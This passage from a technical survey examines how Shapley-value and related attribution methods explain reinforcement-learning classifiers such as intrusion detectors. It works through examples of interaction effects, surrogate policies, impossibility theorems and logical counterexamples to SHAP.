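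A class-level explanation averages signed attributions over the inputs of one class. The small detector labels one input "attack", and the first feature's attribution there is 0.3. Over the three inputs it labels "harmless", the feature's mean attribution is −0.1. These figures group inputs by the detector's label, which is the better choice for explaining the detector. Grouping by the true label gives different figures. If the detector's outputs are the true probabilities, the mean over real attacks is 0.2, because the detector misses some of them.

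A value-range explanation averages a feature's attributions within each interval of its values. For a yes/no feature, that means one average per value, and the first feature gets +0.2 when on and −0.2 when off. Researchers have derived thresholds for network attacks from such averages. In this example, however, the rule "flag if the first feature is on" flags two of the four inputs, and the detector raises an alarm on only one of them. The +0.2 is the correct average of 0.3 and 0.1, but the 0.1 comes from an input that the detector classifies as harmless.

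The method fails completely on a detector that outputs 0.9 when exactly one of two features is on and 0.1 otherwise. Knowing one feature leaves the average output at 0.5, so a feature contributes 0 if it is added first and 0.4 or −0.4 if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.2 on inputs that trigger an alarm and −0.2 on the others. Whether a feature is on or off, its score depends on the other feature and averages 0, even though switching either feature always changes the label.

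| Summary of the first feature's attributions | Alarm needs both features | Alarm needs exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean when the feature is on | +0.2 | 0 |
| Mean when the feature is off | −0.2 | 0 |
| Mean over inputs labelled "attack" | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Mean over inputs labelled "harmless" | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The mean absolute value at least shows that the feature matters. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) describes the same pattern in a tree-based classifier trained on this exactly-one problem. Both features had a SHAP importance of 3.19, although neither is statistically related to the label on its own. The classifier's built-in importance score was concentrated entirely on one feature. But no row of the table shows the rule, which is that an attack requires one feature to be on and the other off. The class-level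 means suggest that both features count towards an attack.

### What averaging does to interactions

The failures above come from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. With two features, any model splits into four parts:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = g_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + g_{12}(x_1, x_2)$$

The term $g_0$ is the average output, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the main effects of the features, and $g_{12}$ is their interaction. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) derives Shapley values from such a decomposition. A feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction that includes it, so $\phi_1 = g_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} g_{12}$.

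With independent features, $g_{12}$ averages to zero at every value of $x_1$, so a value-range explanation keeps the main effect and loses the interaction entirely. The explanation can be computed without Shapley values. In the small detector, the average output is 0.5 among inputs with the first feature on and 0.3 overall, which gives the same +0.2.

The mean absolute value includes the interaction, but the interaction can cancel against the main effect. When only the first feature of the small detector is on, its main effect of 0.2 and its share of the interaction, −0.1, add up to a score of 0.1. *Unifying local and global model explanations* suggests adding the absolute sizes of the parts instead. This gives 0.3 for the small detector and 0.2 for the exactly-one detector, whereas the ordinary mean absolute value is the same for both.

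One can also report the parts separately. Lundberg and colleagues propose SHAP interaction values, a table for each decision with main effects on the diagonal and pairwise interactions elsewhere. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) gives the formula, which for two features is

$$\phi_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

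When both features of the small detector are on, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.1$. Subtracting it from the Shapley value of 0.3 leaves the main effect of 0.2. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) surveys other indices that extend the idea to interactions among more than two features.

The obstacle is computing time. Lundberg and colleagues have a fast, exact algorithm for Shapley values, but it works only for tree-based models, and an RL classifier is usually a neural network. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, they estimated that methods that work on any model would need almost two days of processor time for ordinary Shapley values and more than three years for interaction values.

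Plotting the attributions before averaging them is a check that takes much less computation. The SHAP dependence plots in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) show one dot per record, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical. For the exactly-one detector, each value of a feature has dots at both 0.2 and −0.2. The average is a flat line at zero, but the vertical spread shows that the sign depends on something besides that feature's value.

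Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call the loss of such detail aggregation bias. They trained a small neural network on data where the effect of a feature $x_1$ was $3x_1$ when another feature, $x_3$, was positive, and $-3x_1$ otherwise. The network predicted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 on new data, but the average curve for $x_1$ was nearly flat, which suggested that $x_1$ had no influence.

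Their remedy, GADGET, splits the data into regions where the individual effects are similar. It tries every split on every candidate feature and keeps the one that leaves the least variation, as a decision tree algorithm does. In the neural network example, a single split at $x_3 \approx 0$ removed almost all of the variation. For the exactly-one detector, a split on the second feature would separate the cases where the first feature, when on, scores +0.2 from those where it scores −0.2. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits remove all the variation due to interactions if the candidates include every interacting feature. This may take many regions, each with a separate explanation for an analyst to read.

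The H-statistic indicates whether this effort is worthwhile. It measures the share of the output's variance that comes from interactions between a feature and all the others. It is one third for the small detector and 1 for the exactly-one detector. Herbinger and colleagues point out that nobody has established which values count as high, and that the calculation may rely on unrealistic combinations of feature values. I would still want it next to any value-range explanation.

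### When a zero average hides a feature that matters

People also use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to discard, but a score of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring.

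A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose two features can each be −1, 0 or 1, and exactly one of them is non-zero in every real record. The four possible records are equally common. The table gives a detector's output, with brackets marking combinations that never occur.

| | Second feature −1 | Second feature 0 | Second feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First feature 1** | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |
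| **First feature 0** | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| **First feature −1** | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |

For the record where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the average output falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if the first feature is added before the second, because the average then includes impossible combinations with an output of 0.2. If the first feature is added after the second, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The two contributions cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is zero, as it is for the other three records. Yet when the second feature is 0, the first alone decides whether the output is 0.6 or 0.4, and so whether it is above or below a threshold of 0.5. The second feature, although still 0, gets +0.1 when the first is 1 and −0.1 when the first is 0.

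Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if one also explains the impossible records. A feature's SHAP value is zero on every combination of observed feature values exactly when the model ignores the feature on all of them. In practice, one shuffles each column of the data separately, runs KernelSHAP on the shuffled records and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values. They also prove that if a feature's average is small, removing the feature changes the output little, however poorly KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values.

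The guarantee holds in only one direction. A large score on shuffled data doesn't prove that the classifier uses the feature on real records, because the score may come entirely from records that could never occur.

### Surrogate models

LIME fits a surrogate around one input, but a surrogate can also imitate the classifier over all inputs, which avoids averaging. The usual method is to run the trained policy on many inputs, record the action it chooses for each, and train a decision tree to predict these actions. A tree with two levels of tests can reproduce either of the two-feature detectors exactly, including the interaction. The training algorithm may not find that tree for the exactly-one detector, because no single test improves the prediction at first. If the algorithm only adds tests that immediately improve the prediction, it stops without adding any.

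Surrogates suit one-step classifiers better than they suit game-playing agents. In a game, a wrong move by the surrogate can lead to states that the original policy would never have reached and that the surrogate was not trained on. In one-step classification, a wrong label has no effect on the next record, so held-out records are enough to test how well the surrogate agrees with the classifier.

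The share of inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier agree is often called fidelity, and it can mislead when one class is rare. If a classifier flags 2% of traffic, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 98% of the time. Agreement should therefore be measured separately for each label. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features as the classifier. If two features always have the same value in the data, the classifier may rely on one and the surrogate on the other.

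### SILVER: a readable policy from Shapley values

In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) build a surrogate from attributions instead of directly from decisions. Their method, SILVER, computes a vector of Shapley values for all features in each sampled state. It then groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions, using k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre. Next, it finds states whose vectors are about equally far from two centres, since the policy should be close to switching actions there. A linear regression through these boundary states gives a formula for choosing between the two actions.

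Li and colleagues tested SILVER on policies trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The surrogate for the DQN policy pushes left whenever

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018 > 0$$

where $x$ is the position of the cart, $\theta$ is the angle of the pole, and dots mark their speeds. All three surrogates earned the maximum reward of 500 in ten test episodes.

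This shows that the formulas balance the pole, but not that they describe the networks. The surrogate for PPO gives the cart's position a weight of −0.193 instead of −0.5 and also earns 500, so rather different rules can reach the same score. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the surrogates for PPO and A2C earned more than the original policies, so they must act differently from them in at least some states.

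In the standard version of MountainCar, the position lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07. Within these limits, the printed formulas for PPO and A2C always output "accelerate right", which cannot get the car up the hill. They can't be the policies that did so well in the tests unless Li and colleagues rescaled the features.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended the method to two Atari games with more actions. With many actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action the policy would take. Qian and Zhao therefore run the trained policy on each boundary state, then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the actions it chooses.

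Their method finds one boundary state for each pair of actions, so it finds 36 for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the eighteen of Road Runner. This is very little data to fit a model with 16 features, and a classifier for eight malware families would have only 28 boundary states. The linear regression also predicts the action's number and rounds it down, so 6.37 becomes action 6. This treats arbitrary labels as quantities, the mistake Beechey and colleagues warned against.

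Qian and Zhao measured agreement with the original policy and found that it had little relation to reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with the PPO policy in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with the DQN policy in only 54.7% of states but got a higher reward than the policy. That agreement is far better than guessing among eighteen actions, but an explanation based on the tree would still be wrong for nearly half of the policy's decisions.

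Nothing in SILVER depends on the order of the states, so one could apply it to a one-step classifier. But its linear version would fail on the exactly-one detector. The Shapley vectors would form two perfect clusters, but no straight line separates the inputs that trigger an alarm from those that don't, so any linear rule gets at least one of the four inputs wrong. Another weakness is that the Atari version takes its 16 features from a neural network that compresses the screen, so a test such as "feature 12 is at most 14,173" has no meaning that a person could check.

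### Graphs of abstract states

For an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, a global explanation should also cover what tends to happen next. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) summarise a policy as an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

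The algorithm first groups recorded states by the action the policy takes in them. Within each group, it measures how much the expected future reward differs between states where a yes/no feature is on and states where it is off. It finds the group and feature with the largest difference, splits that group on that feature, and repeats this until all remaining differences are small. It then counts the recorded transitions between groups to obtain the transition probabilities. The features used for the splits describe each group, for example "items 2 and 3 are present".

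Topin and Veloso tested this on simulated production tasks, in which an agent has to make items in the right order. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Graphs built using transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time, and using 80% raised this to 98.7%. The graphs also stayed compact as the number of states grew from 32 to over a billion. However, Topin and Veloso calculated the policies exactly instead of using a neural network, whose estimates of future reward would contain errors.

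The arrows between groups are useless for a one-step classifier, because every group has the same probabilities of leading to each of the others. The splitting also fails. With equal rewards, the small detector expects a reward of 0.8 on all four inputs, because it is 90% sure of its label each time. The algorithm would put three inputs in a "harmless" group, find no difference in expected reward among them, and stop without naming any condition. Another measure could replace expected reward, but comparing averages with a feature on and off can miss the same effects as a value-range explanation. For the exactly-one detector's output, for example, both averages are 0.5. An ordinary decision tree is a better choice for one-step classifiers.

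*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states by how likely the policy is to move between them instead of by action. It then selects states that lie on many of the likely paths out of each group. In a game where an agent crosses four connected rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the selected states are the doors. A stream of unrelated records has no equivalent states to select, because labelling one record does not lead to another.

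Graphs make more sense for systems that choose what to measure before giving a label, because the arrows then describe something the model controls. For SDM-Q, a graph could show which patients get a diagnosis after gene expression alone, which go on to a further test, and how often that test leads to a diagnosis.

### Showing selected decisions

A strategy summary shows people a small sample of an agent's behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, which Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) describe in *TREX*, finds important states in recorded runs and shows each with the moments before and after it. It measures a state's importance by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. In a game, a large gap means that a wrong move would greatly worsen the agent's result, so viewers see how the agent acts when its choice matters a lot.

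The surrounding moments add nothing for a one-step classifier, but the gap can still be used to select individual records. Which records it selects depends on the rewards. With rewards of +1 and −1, the gap between two labels is $2|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the probability that one of them is right. The gap is largest when the model is most certain, so the summary would show easy cases and omit the borderline ones, where an analyst most needs to see what the model does.

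With the unequal rewards of Lin and colleagues and $\lambda = 0.02$, the gap is 2 for a case that is certain to belong to the rare class but only 0.04 for one that is certain to belong to the common class. The summary would therefore consist almost entirely of rare cases. That may suit someone who wants to review alarms, but would give a poor picture of the classifier's ordinary behaviour. Choosing records with a *small* gap would show where the classifier is uncertain, and a random sample for each label would show what it usually does.

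*TREX* also estimates how much each kind of behaviour matters. Rajapakse and colleagues cut recorded runs of simulated robots into segments of 20 steps, cluster similar segments, and train new policies, leaving one cluster out of the data each time. A change in reward indicates what the missing behaviour contributed. Cutting runs into segments requires sequential data, but the same procedure could be applied to a classifier by retraining it without one group of similar records at a time. This would explain how the training data influences the retrained copies, which may differ from the classifier already in use.

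## What the theory proves about attributions

Proofs can settle some questions about attributions without an experiment. A theorem about a class of functions applies to every network in that class, regardless of how it was trained, so most of the results below apply directly to RL classifiers.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues analyse what an attribution should explain in a framework called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). Its extended version separates an agent's behaviour (the probability that it takes an action), the outcome (the return it collects) and the prediction (an estimate of that return, such as a Q-value). All three use the same Shapley formula but different characteristic functions. The table gives the value of each function when only the features in a set $C$ are known in state $s$.

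| What to explain | Value of the known features |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average probability of the action, over all visited states that share the known values |
| Outcome | Expected return from $s$ if the agent uses those average probabilities in $s$ and its normal policy elsewhere |
| Prediction | Average predicted return, over all visited states that share the known values |

The value for behaviour is $E[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C]$, where $\pi(S,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $S$ and the expectation weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that use only the features in $C$, this averaged policy has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy. That makes it a reasonable guess at what the agent would do with only those features.

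One of their examples is a small grid in which the best move is always North. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so moving North is worth 8 from the bottom row, two steps from the goal, and 9 from the row above. The agent visits the four squares equally often, so if neither coordinate is known, the average Q-value of North is 8.5. For a square in the bottom row, learning the row lowers this to 8, whether or not the column is known. The vertical coordinate therefore gets an attribution of −0.5, and the horizontal one gets 0.

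Yet the agent moves North everywhere. Hiding the row changes neither the agent's move nor its return of 8, so both coordinates get 0 for behaviour and for outcome. The −0.5 is correct for the prediction, because an observer who learns the row can better estimate the return, but it doesn't explain the move.

Conversely, features that affect the outcome can get an attribution of 0 for the prediction. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every position. When the opponent has two marks in a line, every square gets an attribution of 0 for the prediction, including the two marks that force the agent to block. Those two marks get the highest attributions for the outcome.

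A one-step classifier can show the same mismatch as the grid. Suppose a detector has one feature, which is on half the time, and always answers "attack". The Q-value of "attack" is 0.9 when the feature is on and 0.3 when it is off. With rewards of +1 and −1, these values correspond to a 95% and a 65% chance of an attack, so "attack" is the better answer either way. When the feature is on, its attribution for prediction is $0.9 - 0.6 = +0.3$, where 0.6 is the average Q-value. Its attribution for behaviour is 0 because the detector answers "attack" with probability 1 whether or not the feature is known, and its attribution for outcome is 0 because the expected reward on this record stays at 0.9. An analyst who took the +0.3 as a reason for the alarm would be wrong, since the detector would have raised it anyway.

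Explaining the difference $Q(\text{attack}) - Q(\text{harmless})$ doesn't help here. The difference is 1.8 when the feature is on and 0.6 when it is off, so the feature gets an attribution of +0.6. One has to explain the label itself to get an attribution of 0.

Outcome explanations add little for a one-step classifier with two labels. If "attack" would earn $r_a$ on average on this record and "harmless" would earn $r_h$, and the classifier chooses "attack" with probability $\pi(C)$ given the known features, then the expected reward is $r_h + (r_a - r_h)\,\pi(C)$. By linearity, each feature's attribution for outcome is its attribution for the probability of "attack" times $r_a - r_h$. This factor doesn't change the ranking of the features by size, and nobody knows its exact value for a new record. Outcome explanations are more useful for a system like SDM-Q, whose actions lead to further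 tests and costs.

Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which explains that function's predictions. Running SHAP on PPO's critic likewise explains the critic's predictions, and the critic plays no part in choosing the label.

People can read too much into attributions even when they are precisely defined. In their first paper, Beechey and colleagues gave a detailed and convincing reason why a simulated taxi's vertical coordinate contributed more to its performance than its horizontal one. They later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values, so they had explained the wrong result.

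### The cost of computing the values

The computation needed for one exact SVERL explanation grows with the number of states times $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to approximate the Shapley values. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns the characteristic function. Another learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once, so each explanation takes a single pass through the trained network.

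FastSVERL was tested on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The smallest has 8 features and 53 states, few enough to compute the exact values, and the mean squared error against them was below 0.01. The largest has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, so one exact explanation of behaviour would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$ evaluations. On that version, the network for the characteristic function converged after about 1.2 million training updates and the network for the Shapley values after about 0.7 million. Both numbers are close to those for a version with 24 features.

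Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that convergence doesn't establish accuracy. At this size there are no exact values to compare with, and the second network learns from the first one's approximations, including their errors. In the small game, these errors made the final Shapley values less accurate.

A variant avoids this by doing without a network for the characteristic function. At each update, it draws one state that shares the known feature values and uses the policy's output for that state as a noisy estimate of the characteristic value. The variant halved total training time in the small game and was as accurate as training on exact characteristic values. It is harder to apply when features are continuous, because few or no recorded states share exactly the same values.

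One-step classification is easier, since the visited states are the records in the data and there are no later steps to simulate. But the explanation would still come from another opaque network, whose errors an analyst can't see in the output.

### What to assume about unknown features

SVERL averages over states that share the known values, which gives conditional Shapley values. KernelSHAP fills in the unknown values without regard to the known ones, which gives marginal Shapley values. The two can differ greatly when features depend on each other.

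Suppose a model reads only feature 1 and outputs 0.9 if that feature is on and 0.1 if it is off. Feature 2 always has the same value as feature 1, and both are on half the time. The table shows the calculation for a record with both on.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output, feature 1 known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average output, feature 2 known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
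| Output, both known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of feature 1** | **0.4** | **0.2** |
| **Shapley value of feature 2** | **0** | **0.2** |

The argument for marginal values is that they show that the model never uses feature 2. The ransomware detector, for example, relies on a quirk of the recording machine. If rapid file encryption accompanied that quirk in every record, conditional values would give encryption half the credit, and the analyst would see a plausible reason that plays no part in the model. Conditional values would also be the same for a detector that uses only encryption, because the two detectors give the same output on every real record.

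The argument for conditional values is that marginal values depend on off-manifold inputs, which here are records with one feature on and the other off. We know what the model does on these records because we know its formula. But a neural network trained on data where the two features always agree gets no feedback on them, so its output there may be arbitrary. Suppose a network matches the original model on all real records, but outputs 0 when only feature 1 is on and 1 when only feature 2 is on. Its marginal values are −0.05 for feature 1 and 0.45 for feature 2, although the two models are indistinguishable in use.

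Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional values because, they argue, the change in a policy's output has no clear meaning when the policy is queried on a state that cannot exist. Marginal values give zero to unused features, but they consider this a minor advantage because neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree. Explanations that depend on off-manifold inputs also create a security problem. Because these inputs never occur in normal use, someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can manipulate the explanations without changing any real decision.

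If faithfulness means matching what determines the output, marginal values are more faithful in the original example. An attacker who can change feature 2 alone would gain nothing by doing so, and only the marginal values show this. But such an attacker could also produce the mismatched record, so the network's output on that record would matter in practice. When no one can change one feature without the other, conditional values correctly describe which features carry the information the output depends on, but they can't identify which features the model uses.

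Conditional values also require an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and that estimate can be wrong. A system like SDM-Q avoids part of this problem because it has to make decisions before all the test results are in. One can therefore withhold a result and record what the system does, as long as the remaining combination of results could occur in normal use.

Correlated features cause a further problem when a team retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). The short core proof, also given in the proof-checking language Lean, assumes only the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models can rely on different features. In the example above, one training run might produce a model that uses feature 1, and another a model that uses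 feature 2. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, a stable one must stay the same across models, and a complete one must rank one of the two features above the other. A team that wants to explain the detector it has deployed should give up stability and accept that the top feature may change after the next training run.

### What one attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear, one can't in general conclude from an attribution of +0.2 that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from an attribution of zero that changing it would have no effect. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that drew the second kind of conclusion, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect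 on patients' survival.

A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output taken over the baseline data. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the Shapley axioms. It requires that when a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Both conditions hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the record.

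The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously within some interval around its current value, and that some of the baseline data lie outside that interval. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that any behaviour inside the interval can continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Now choose any two ways the output could respond inside the interval, such as rising or falling with the feature. An analyst uses the attribution to decide which one the model has. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "rising" for any model that rises in this way, and specificity is the lowest probability of answering "falling" for any that falls. The theorem states that

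$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness fixes the attribution as the output minus the average output. If the output is 0.5 and the average is 0.3, the attribution is +0.2, whatever the slope at the record. A curve that rises through 0.5 at the record and one that falls through it both get this attribution if their values far from the record are adjusted so that each curve averages 0.3. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

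This worst-case result shows that an attribution alone guarantees nothing about how the model responds to a change, but not that attributions are useless for a typical trained classifier. The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and it doesn't cover LIME, SmoothGrad or blurring, which are not complete in this sense. As stated, it also doesn't cover yes/no features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof carries over to discrete features with more than a few values. For a small enough change, the plain gradient gives the right answer, while SHAP can still fail because it depends on outputs far from the record.

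Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often the sign of an attribution is misleading. They used a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and baseline data in which the mean of $x^n$ was between 0.5 and 1. At $x = 1$, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for at least a quarter of the curves.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. These networks were supervised, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about RL classifiers,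 but the theorem applies to any network with enough capacity, however it was trained.

The proposed alternative is to change the feature many times and record the output. Suppose we want to know whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% moves an X-ray classifier's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so testing one feature takes far fewer.

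All of this is consistent with the guarantee from Bhattacharjee and colleagues that one can safely drop a feature whose average absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is small. Their guarantee uses attributions for records across the whole range of the data, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider what one can learn from a single record's attributions.

### Counterexamples from logic

Another group of researchers compares Shapley values with a logical definition of importance. A set of features is sufficient for a record's label if fixing those features at their current values keeps the label the same however the other features vary. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023)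 tests Shapley values against this definition, requiring them to be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones.

The small detector with two features already fails it. When only the first feature is on, the second being off guarantees "harmless". The first feature is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is +0.1.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a more serious example. Their decision tree has four yes/no features and outputs 1 only if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the others is on. When all four are off, the output is 0, and keeping features 2, 3 and 4 off is enough to guarantee that output. Feature 1 is irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. This happens because all three inputs with an output of 1 have feature 1 off, so learning that it is off doubles the average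 output from 3/16 to 3/8.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features on all 16 inputs. The table shows how many functions have each problem on at least one input, and how many of the roughly one million function-input pairs have it.

| Problem | Functions | Function–input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
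| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of functions, but the last column better indicates how often an analyst would meet the problem. Even that column gives every possible function equal weight, and trained classifiers are not a random sample of them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that counterexamples exist for any number of features from three up. If the same record must have both a relevant feature with a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one with a non-zero value, the proof holds from four features up. Neither result shows that counterexamples are common in trained models.

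Choosing between marginal and conditional values can't remove these counterexamples. Marques-Silva and Huang treat all inputs as equally likely, which makes the features independent, so both versions give the same numbers.

The problem also occurs with numerical outputs, so it could affect Q-values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two features that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 is on and −0.5 if it is off. For the record with both on, feature 1 alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0. Adding feature 1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two contributions cancel. Feature 2 gets 0.25, although it has no effect while feature 1 is on.

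*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows with counterexamples that SHAP scores can also fail on smoother models. The models in these counterexamples are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast the output can change as the input changes. For numerical outputs, the condition "the label never changes" becomes "the output changes by no more than a chosen threshold".

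How much these examples matter depends on the analyst's question. In the four-feature tree, the large value for feature 1 reflects its control over whether the other features can affect the output. If feature 1 were on, the output would be 0 whatever the others were. Because it is off, switching on any one of the others changes the output to 1. This can help an analyst who wants to know how the record differs from the average. But a ranking with feature 1 at the top would mislead an analyst who wants to know what fixed this output, and that is usually what analysts want to know when they ask why the detector classified a record as harmless.

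### Repairs and replies

The critics propose to keep the Shapley formula and change the characteristic function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to averaging the model's output. Its replacement is

$$v(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } C \text{ are sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the four-feature tree, features 2, 3 and 4 now get 1/3 each and feature 1 gets 0. In the model with numerical outputs, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes a similar approach in database theory. That approach measures how much each fact contributes to a query's answer by applying the Shapley formula directly to whether a subset of the facts yields that answer.

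This repair is appealing for RL classifiers because it explains the label, so it works the same way whether the network outputs logits, probabilities or Q-values. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes nothing as long as the labels stay the same. The repair also avoids averaging the numbers assigned to malware families, because it only checks whether the family changes. However, its scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the model's confidence.

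The main difficulty is checking sufficiency, which requires a guarantee over every possible input and is computationally hard for complex models. nuSHAP, a tool from Létoffé and colleagues, can therefore check a sample of inputs instead. A set of features then counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features also has the same label. If the sample is a training set with continuous features, a single feature may pass only because no other record has exactly the same value. If the sample is the mixed records that SHAP generates, it may include off-manifold inputs.

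They compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven combinations of dataset and classifier, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 and 0.70 on two of the smaller datasets, 0.21 or less on six of the others, and zero for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools is therefore too strong for the first two datasets. The low figures show that the choice of characteristic function has large effects in practice, but not which ranking is more faithful, because nuSHAP's own definition of importance serves as the standard.

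The critics also found fault with their own repair. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) note in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that it neglects sets of features that are not sufficient, although these also carry information. Holding such a set fixed still allows some adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that receive a different label, but it may rule out many others. Their new scores measure how effectively each feature excludes adversarial examples. One version uses Shapley values, which give equal weight to every order in which features can be added, and the other uses the Banzhaf index, which gives equal weight to every group of features.

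Defenders of SHAP have mostly pointed to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence that cites discoveries made with SHAP and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper, and they reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Other researchers suggest that domain experts should check SHAP's results, which Létoffé and colleagues consider error-prone for complex models. Experts can also judge only an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

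## Case reports: intrusion detectors explained with SHAP

Researchers have used SHAP to explain RL classifiers that detect network intrusions. These classifiers receive summary features of a connection, such as its duration and protocol, and label the connection as harmless or an attack. Larriva-Novo and colleagues published the most detailed of these case reports in December 2024. They knew of no earlier work that explained an RL classifier on intrusion data.

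### A detector for nine kinds of attack

They used a reduced version of UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of artificially generated network traffic, with 175,341 training and 82,332 test records. They discarded all harmless records and trained the model to distinguish nine kinds of attack: analysis, backdoor, denial of service (DoS), exploits, fuzzers, generic, reconnaissance, shellcode and worms. "Analysis" covers port scans, spam and attacks through web pages.

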